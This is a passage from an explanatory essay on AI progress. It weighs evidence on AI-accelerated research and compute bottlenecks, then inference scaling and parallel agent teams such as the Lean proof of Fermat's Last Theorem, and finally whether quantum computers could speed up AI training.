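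The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that reading hard to defend. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

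Even a true doubling would not mean that the loop had become self-sustaining. At 9% per ECI point and a slope of 6.5, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. A gain in efficiency then leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, and a third 0.36 times as large as the first. The sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … approaches 2.5. In this model, a loop well below the threshold would eventually make algorithmic progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and progress would stay at that pace as long as people kept adding researchers and compute. METR's results at Anthropic fit this case as well as they fit the start of a runaway acceleration.

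An experiment could measure the missing elasticity more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. That speed-up would reach 15% per ECI point only if the two models were less than about four points apart. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and it measured human working time, which is only one input to research.

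### Compute as a bottleneck

Research also needs compute for experiments. How much a shortage of it would matter depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives labour (L) and experimental compute (E) equal weight, research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

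If AI multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed, the results differ greatly:

| σ | Research effort with 10× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |
| 1 (a limiting case of the formula) | 3.2× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |

When σ is below one, labour and compute are complements, so a fixed supply of compute caps progress no matter how many AI researchers a company runs.

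Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. Their second model allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that the same amount of compute is enough for fewer of them each year. In that model, labour and compute were strong complements. They could not tell from the data which model is right.

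The recent doubling in pace that Davidson cites counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks, since research labour accelerated and the growth of compute did not. But it does not rule out a slightly higher ceiling. In the table's last row, tenfold labour brings research effort to 1.8 times its old level, and adding more labour can never take it past two. Davidson also allows that progress may depend on algorithms that only work in larger training runs. Even so, Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast without any self-sustaining acceleration.

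Human labour could be a bottleneck too, if AI systems remain poor at choosing which problems are worth working on. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell has suggested that a company with millions of automated researchers might be unable to divide the work among them and combine the results.

AI may also improve some algorithms and not others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts," in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve uses most of the resources, much as in Amdahl's law.

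The NanoGPT speedrun shows diminishing returns on a small scale. METR let AI agents search for ways to train the model faster and tracked how much they spent. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain, more than the agents did at first, but they kept finding improvements.

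### Narrow and broad capabilities

For the loop to work, AI systems only need to be good at improving AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones continued to improve at their old pace. This is plausible because a computer can check immediately whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so a model can practise such tasks millions of times. It gets no comparable feedback on whether a business plan or a legal strategy was good.

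Progress so far has been uneven in this way. Epoch AI checked several measures of capability for acceleration and found it in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems run without external tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Progress may not have accelerated either on skills that can't be graded automatically, which few benchmarks cover.

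Tests on ordinary work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. Naam used the ECI to estimate each model's time horizon at 80% reliability, and the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

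The size of that gap depends partly on how comparable the tasks are. METR's problems are self-contained and known to be solvable, while an employee may ask for something vague or impossible, which counts as a failure for the model even if no person could have done it. Naam's conversion from ECI to time horizons adds its own error. But these errors would have to be very large to explain away a 33-fold difference, and they would not obviously explain why the internal horizon has also grown more slowly. A tenfold increase in training compute that adds 10 points to the ECI may therefore add much less to what a model can do in an office, and a loop that improves algorithms may do little to close the gap.

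## Does running a model faster or for longer make it more capable?

Training fixes a model's parameters, but its performance also depends on how much computation it gets for each question. A faster chip alone only makes the answer arrive sooner. Anthropic, for example, offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). The wording of an answer may vary, because models choose tokens partly at random, but the chance that it is correct should stay the same. The result can improve if the user spends the time saved on longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

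### Longer reasoning

A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce the next token. It can carry out more steps by writing down intermediate results, because each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers, and that pass can use what it has already written. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two results to get 4,042.

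How much this helps depends on the task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They picked questions that at least one model had answered wrong, and grouped them into families of four close variants. Their main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each.

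When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, this score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting objects. More reasoning probably helps little with vision because it can only work with what the model has already extracted from the image. If the model has mistaken two overlapping keys for one, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong count. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, though, and a model that could crop and enlarge the image might use the extra time to look again.

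The gain in mathematics is smaller than it looks because the score requires sixteen correct answers. A model with a 96% chance of getting each answer right, independent of the others, would get all sixteen right only about 52% of the time. So longer reasoning may have removed only a few mistakes per hundred answers, though that matters a lot when nobody is checking the work.

Returns from more reasoning can also diminish quickly. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, but low effort produced 78% of that improvement. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

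### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
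| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. But an answer picked at random from those hundred is still right only 1% of the time, so repetition helps only if there is a way to identify a correct answer.

In formal mathematics, a program called Lean can do this, because it checks every step of a proof and accepts only valid ones. Most checkers are less reliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. That answer is right with probability

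*p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

If a checker is 20 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, an accepted answer has a 69% chance of being right when the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, but only a 2% chance when it succeeds on 0.1%. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something without making the accepted answer more likely to be right, so harder problems need better checkers.

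Without a way to check answers, the user can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the mistakes are scattered. If 30% of answers are right and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote almost always picks the right one. But if one mistake comes up 40% of the time, a larger vote makes that mistake more likely to win.

The formula also assumes that a model that fails a question is just as likely to get it right on the next attempt. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark. If it has a 50% chance on every question, ten attempts at a question will include a right answer 99.9% of the time. If it always gets half of the questions right and never the other half, ten attempts leave its score at 50%. The best model in Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, was close to the second case. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly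 with one attempt and 97.9% with the best of four. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna improved more, from 74.8% to 85.4%.

Attempts can also fail together because they all pursue the same wrong idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) call this an idea basin in *The New Science of Managing Agents*. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. A more structured system, which made agents explore alternatives and had a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. The sample is small, so the structured system solved only five more problems than the team of four.

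### Steps that have to happen in order

Some problems need a long chain of steps, which running many short attempts in parallel does not provide. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many blanks independently, so several players could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra players would have to wait for those to be filled in.

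Liu and colleagues make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output, and its width is how many gates can operate at once. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size, and a width that grows no faster than a power of the input size itself. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Adding a million numbers is parallel, because many processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in 20 rounds. A single processor would need 999,999 additions in a row.

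Rule 110 is probably an example of a serial problem. It consists of a row of cells, each on or off, and eight rules that determine each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. To find out what the row looks like after a million steps, a computer apparently has to work through the steps in order, however many processors it has. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

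According to the serial scaling hypothesis, mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning are also inherently serial, so AI systems need longer chains of computation as well as more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer reasoning consistently beat taking the most common answer from several attempts, using the same total number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy levelled off with voting but kept rising with longer reasoning until the model reached its text limit.

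Voting is a weak form of parallel computation, though, because nothing checks the answers. The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or get close enough.

Faster chips shorten a serial calculation, in which each step depends on the one before, but adding more chips does not. For example, a serial calculation that takes 30 days would take 15 on chips that run twice as fast, but would still take 30 with a thousand extra chips of the original speed.

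### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Formal mathematics suits parallel work unusually well. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents wrote out a simplified version of it in Lean, with every step explicit. They finished in 11 days, after producing about six billion tokens. A single agent working at Claude Opus 5's standard speed of about 53 tokens a second would have taken more than three and a half years to write that much.

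The agents could share the work because the proof breaks down into about 29,500 smaller theorems. A platform called Prove2Me kept these in a single linked structure, so an agent could see which statements were ready to prove and work on one without waiting for the rest. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, describes this structure as the key idea.

Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Agents could also waste time trying to prove false statements, so other agents usually checked each new statement before work on it began. These checks caught several false statements early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

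In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the proof with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours. This was about nine times as fast as the original and used a third of the tokens. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding agents, because the new team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the original proof.

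Both projects formalized a known argument. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization. Parallel agents have since produced new mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in September that 10,000 OpenAI agents had resolved a Millennium Prize problem by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean also checked that proof.

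Software offers similar opportunities. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler that could build the Linux operating system, for $20,000. But coordination does not always make agents more efficient. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, according to a Chinese account by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. About half of the group's finds were in code the separate agents had not been asked to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each search found some that the other missed.

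### How many researchers can work at once?

Research is harder to divide than a proof whose outline is already known. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

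Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing and recombining work parallelization technology. In this model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. If AI automates research, research effort could grow very quickly. The usual argument for explosive progress still holds if parallelization technology keeps up. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the frontier of technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

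AI research has two particular bottlenecks. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment, because training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Copies of one model have similar biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

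Hardly anyone has measured how much this matters. Trammell suggests testing it by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun. The Fermat project provides a little evidence. Its agents failed at the task, then succeeded once they had a better way to divide it, but somebody first had to build the platform that let them do so.

### Trading training for inference

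A developer can often reach the same score by training a larger model or by letting a smaller one use more computation per answer. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that, as a rule of thumb, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Their estimate predates today's reasoning models. Toby Ord gives a similar range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute.

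Newer models fit this fairly well. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, larger models needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although MIRI's text gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times.

The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third of the arithmetic. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times as much compute.

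Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many questions people ask. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might use roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Training the smaller model instead saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each answer then takes an extra 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which cancels out the saving after about 2.6 billion answers. The smaller model is therefore a good choice for a few very hard problems, but not for a popular assistant. Epoch AI notes that the exchange often works over only a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

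### Does longer reasoning cost too much?

If AI agents manage longer tasks only because companies spend more on each one, the longest tasks may be possible but not worth paying for. Ord examines this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* by dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the time a person would need for it. For example, if a model with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes Ord as concluding that the cost of the tasks may be growing even faster than their length.

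Hourly cost is the right comparison because people also charge more for longer jobs. A later model that costs $40 on an eight-hour task costs four times as much as the earlier one, but it is no more expensive relative to human labour. Agents become less competitive only if their hourly cost rises.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. On this view, developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. They would then struggle to replace long reasoning with a single large investment in training, and users would have to pay for that reasoning with every answer.

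Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of any given capability falls fast. If prices for the same quality fall fivefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, a hundredfold increase in cost is cancelled out in under three years. Both views can be right, because a given level of performance gets cheaper each year even as the best available performance gets more expensive.

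### Speed and quality superintelligence

Philosophers and writers distinguished faster thinking from better thinking long before language models could reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A human mind running a million times as fast could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day, but it might still never have certain ideas. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many lesser minds and resembles a large team of agents.

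Vernor Vinge made a similar point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, which let them design the next processors sooner. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which are better at designing machines. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers points out that they work well together. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months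 and so on in outside time. An infinite number of generations would then take 4 years in total, and both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level in that time, if physics allowed it.

The conclusion depends on every part of the work speeding up. If building each new processor also always takes six months in a factory, ten generations take nine years. By then the newest machine would be about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent as the first, and each further generation would still take at least six months.

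Speed is easiest to distinguish from quality in a mind that cannot change, but this is harder when the mind can use extra time to search, take notes or learn.

A program with no insight could find a proof of any provable theorem by listing every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one with Lean. In principle, then, speed can replace quality wherever a reliable checker exists. In practice, the search takes far too long. With 50 symbols to choose from, each additional symbol makes the search 50 times as long, so a computer a million times as fast could find proofs only three or four symbols longer. With the same speed-up, a mathematician who could narrow each choice to two symbols could find proofs about 20 symbols longer. So better judgement makes speed more valuable. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for the board game Hex, where additional search improved play at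 every level of training.

Notes let a mind work on problems too large for its memory. People use pencil and paper for this, and the Fermat agents used a shared record of what they had proved. But a mind must also understand its notes and choose what to do next, which the dog could not do however long it lived.

Running a model faster or for longer can make it more capable if the model is trained on the results. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen without search. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves immediately, and repeated the cycle. By the end, the network alone played about as well as the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat a professional in 2015. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a laboratory working on language models can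 likewise use extra inference to answer users' questions or to train its next model.

This kind of practice needs feedback, which AlphaGo Zero got from the rules of Go. A model that counts two overlapping keys as one could look at a million more pictures and learn nothing about counting unless it was also given the correct counts.

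## Would quantum computers make AI more capable?

A faster chip performs the same steps in less time. A quantum computer would solve certain problems in far fewer steps, although each step would take much longer than on an ordinary chip. It could improve AI only if AI depends on such problems and the saving in steps outweighs the slower pace. Researchers have proved that quantum computers would have large advantages on some learning tasks, but nobody has shown that one could train or run a general-purpose model better than ordinary computers can.

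### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of both, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives a 0 or a 1 and destroys the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. (Amplitudes can be complex, but positive and negative numbers are enough here.) A set of *n* qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of *n* bits, so 300 qubits have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

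Quantum computers get their advantage from interference, in which amplitudes with opposite signs cancel and amplitudes with the same sign add up. A quantum computer can carry out a calculation on a superposition of all possible inputs, which is why people often say that it tries every answer at once. But measuring at that point would give the result for one input picked at random, which an ordinary computer can also do. A useful quantum algorithm therefore arranges its steps so that the wrong answers mostly cancel before the measurement.

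Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm can find a prize hidden in one of four boxes with a single check. A person opening boxes might need three checks to know where it is. The algorithm starts with an amplitude of ½ for each box, so a measurement would find the prize a quarter of the time. The check flips the sign of the right box's amplitude, which gives ½, ½, −½ and ½, with an average of ¼. The next step replaces each amplitude *a* with 2 × ¼ − *a*. This turns every ½ into 0 and the −½ into 1, so a measurement now finds the prize with certainty.

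With *N* boxes, the algorithm needs about 0.79 × √*N* checks, which is a quadratic speed-up. For a million boxes, that is about 785 checks, compared with an average of 500,000 for opening them one by one. An exponential speed-up would cut a million steps to about 20, but Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015), cites a proof that this is impossible for a search that can only check candidates. The program described earlier, which looks for proofs by listing every string of 50 symbols, could search strings twice as long with the same number of checks, but each extra symbol would still make the search seven times as long.

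Qubits are also a poor place to store knowledge. The amplitudes of 34 qubits could hold all the parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model. However, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) explains that a theorem Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 limits this kind of storage. Nobody can retrieve more than *n* bits of information from *n* qubits, so measuring those 34 qubits would return at most 34 bits.

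BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, with only a small chance of error. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. BQP includes factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Most researchers believe it does not include the NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved this. These are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and they include many scheduling and design problems. Aaronson expects at most a modest speed-up for such problems, and is unsure even of that. Some physics problems are probably also too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently, and *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives the example of finding a system's lowest-energy state.

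A classical computer could eventually compute anything that a quantum computer can. A classical program can keep a list of all the quantum computer's amplitudes and update it after every step. Each additional qubit doubles the length of the list, so this soon becomes impractical, but with unlimited time and memory the program would get the same probabilities. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Doing so would require hypercomputation, which quantum computers are not capable of.

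Tomašev and colleagues note that a quantum computer could also run any existing neural network and get identical outputs. This would be pointless, because classical chips do it more efficiently.

### When does a quadratic speed-up pay off?

Suppose a classical computer needs *M*² checks to solve a problem and each takes a time t_c, while a quantum computer needs only *M* checks but each takes t_q. The quantum computer is faster when

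*M* · t_q < *M*² · t_c, which means *M* > t_q/t_c.

At the break-even point *M* equals t_q/t_c, and the quantum computer's running time is

*M* · t_q = t_q²/t_c.

If a quantum computer would solve a problem in less than the break-even time, a classical computer would solve it even sooner. This time grows with the square of t_q, the time each quantum step takes, so making the steps ten times as slow makes the break-even time a hundred times as long.

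Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated both times. They assumed that one basic logic operation on an error-corrected quantum computer takes about 170 microseconds, and that even the simplest useful check needs 100 of them, or 17 milliseconds. A classical processor core can do the same 100 operations in 33 nanoseconds. The break-even time is therefore

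0.017² / (3.3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8,800 seconds, or 2.4 hours.

This estimate favors the quantum computer because it assumes the classical search runs on only one processor core. Most searches of this kind are easy to divide among many processors. If parallel processing makes the classical search *S* times as fast, the break-even time becomes *S* times as long. Babbush and colleagues also analyzed a realistic case, simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes and keeping mostly the helpful ones. In that case, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds.

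| Speed-up | Simplest check, one core | Simplest check, 1,000× parallel | Annealing, one core | Annealing, 1,000× parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 320 days | 880 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 58 minutes | 1.3 days |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |

A quartic speed-up, where the classical computer needs *M*⁴ checks and the quantum computer needs *M*, would be practical even if the classical computer used a thousand processors. But few problems have a known speed-up that large, and annealing is not one of them.

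*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reached the same conclusion by comparing whole machines. It considered a future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and an operation time of 10 microseconds, far beyond anything that exists. That computer would perform about 10,500 arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs 195 trillion.

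Classical hardware has since improved. An H100, counted the same way, performs about 500 trillion operations a second. If each check consisted of a single 16-bit operation, the imagined quantum computer would need about 52 days to overtake one H100, compared with about 20 days for the A100, and about 14,000 years to overtake 100,000 H100s.

A useful check in AI takes far more than one operation. Suppose Grover's algorithm searched for the best answer to a question, using a 10-billion-parameter model to score each candidate. Even if the model processed only one token per candidate, each check would take about 10 billion multiplications. The quantum computer would then have to run for about 1.4 billion years to catch up with a single H100.

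Faster quantum operations would greatly reduce the break-even time, which falls with the square of their speed. A hundredfold increase in speed would cut the 100 days in the table to 15 minutes, though annealing would still take 32 days. Developers could achieve some of this reduction by using more qubits. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) found that running operations in parallel can shorten a calculation by a larger factor than the increase in qubits. But *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, says quantum operations are unlikely ever to be faster than classical ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

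Later studies have mostly agreed with Babbush and colleagues, according to *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026). *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) gives a more hopeful estimate. On a hard type of logic puzzle with 179 variables, a quantum computer could beat the best classical solvers within a few hours, even if those solvers run in parallel. The quantum computer would need about 74 million physical qubits, and the algorithm's speed-up ranges from quadratic to quartic depending on its settings.

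### Exponential speed-ups and their conditions

An exponential speed-up would make up for slow operations. The best-known candidate in machine learning is HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008 to solve systems of linear equations. Many simple learning methods, such as fitting a line to data, work by solving such a system. A classical computer needs at least a billion steps just to write down the solution to a billion equations. HHL's running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30.

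Aaronson set out four conditions that HHL has to meet to keep this advantage. The first is that the numbers on the right-hand side of the equations must be loaded quickly into the quantum computer's amplitudes. If loading takes a step for each number, the speed-up is lost before the calculation starts. Most proposals assume a quantum memory that can look up many numbers in superposition, which nobody has built at a useful scale. Aaronson points out that if such a memory needed an active processor for each number it stored, those processors could solve the equations quickly without a quantum computer.

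The matrix, the table of coefficients in the equations, should also be sparse, with only a few nonzero entries in each row, and the quantum computer must be able to find those entries quickly. The matrix must be well-conditioned too, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

The last condition is that the user needs only a little information about the solution. HHL leaves the solution in the amplitudes of a few dozen qubits, and a measurement reveals only a little about it, such as the position of an unusually large entry. Reading out all billion numbers requires repeating the calculation around a billion times or more.

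Large language models fit these conditions badly. Their training data comes from the outside world, their matrices are mostly dense, and developers need all the parameters at the end. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical quantum computer could take in about one gigabit of data a second, 10,000 times less than an A100. At that rate, reading a 10-billion-parameter model once would take 160 seconds, compared with 6 milliseconds on an H100.

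Even when a problem meets all four conditions, a classical computer may be able to exploit them too. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any classical method then known. It assumed the data was stored in a tree of partial sums, which let the quantum computer load it quickly. Aaronson introduced a student, Ewin Tang, to the question of whether a classical algorithm could do as well.

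Tang published a fast classical algorithm for making recommendations in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). The tree that stores the data for the quantum algorithm also lets a classical computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to be picked than small ones. A modest random sample then contains enough information to make a good recommendation. Like the quantum algorithm's running time, that of Tang's algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers and products. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) explains that the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage had come entirely from the assumption about how the data was stored.

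Researchers call this dequantization and have since dequantized several other quantum learning algorithms. The classical versions are still slower. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) describes the gap as quartic and tight, meaning that better classical algorithms cannot close it. A quartic speed-up could be useful, according to Babbush and colleagues' calculation, but only if the data is already in a form that a quantum computer can load quickly.

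### Training a neural network with HHL

Liu et al. (not the team behind the serial scaling hypothesis) proposed applying HHL to the whole training process. They argued that training time could then grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each training step normally changes the parameters in a nonlinear way. The method treats products of parameters as additional unknowns, which makes each step approximately linear, and then combines all the steps into one enormous system of linear equations for HHL to solve.

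*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long this would take for 100 training steps of an image classifier. It assumes that each resource-intensive quantum operation takes only 10 nanoseconds and that training changes only about 100 parameters that matter.

| What the comparison includes | Break-even size (parameters) | Break-even time |
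|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 1,000 | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| Also loading the data and reading out the result | 1 million | 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

The first two rows compare HHL with a classical program that solves the same equations, but nobody would train a network that way. Only the last row compares HHL with normal training. Most of the time goes into reading out the result, because each measurement destroys the solution. To recover 100 parameters with an error of 1%, the quantum computer has to solve the equations about ten billion times.

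Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic about quantum computers. Wolf and colleagues used an older version of the solver, the only one with a published estimate of the resources it would need on error-corrected hardware. Judging by how the two versions scale, the newer one might be a few hundred thousand times as fast, but the computation would still take millions of years. Many quantum computers could also share the repeated runs. Another assumption favors the quantum computer: the classical computer in the comparison performs only a billion operations a second, and a single H100 in normal use is about 400,000 times as fast.

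Better hardware would not restore the exponential advantage. The quantum method still requires a classical computer to first calculate how the network's error depends on each parameter, which takes longer the more parameters there are. It requires this calculation once every 100 training steps, while ordinary training requires it at every step, so the speedup cannot exceed about a hundredfold. If a tenth of the network's parameters have to be read out, the quantum method is slower than ordinary training at any network size.

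### Quantum neural networks

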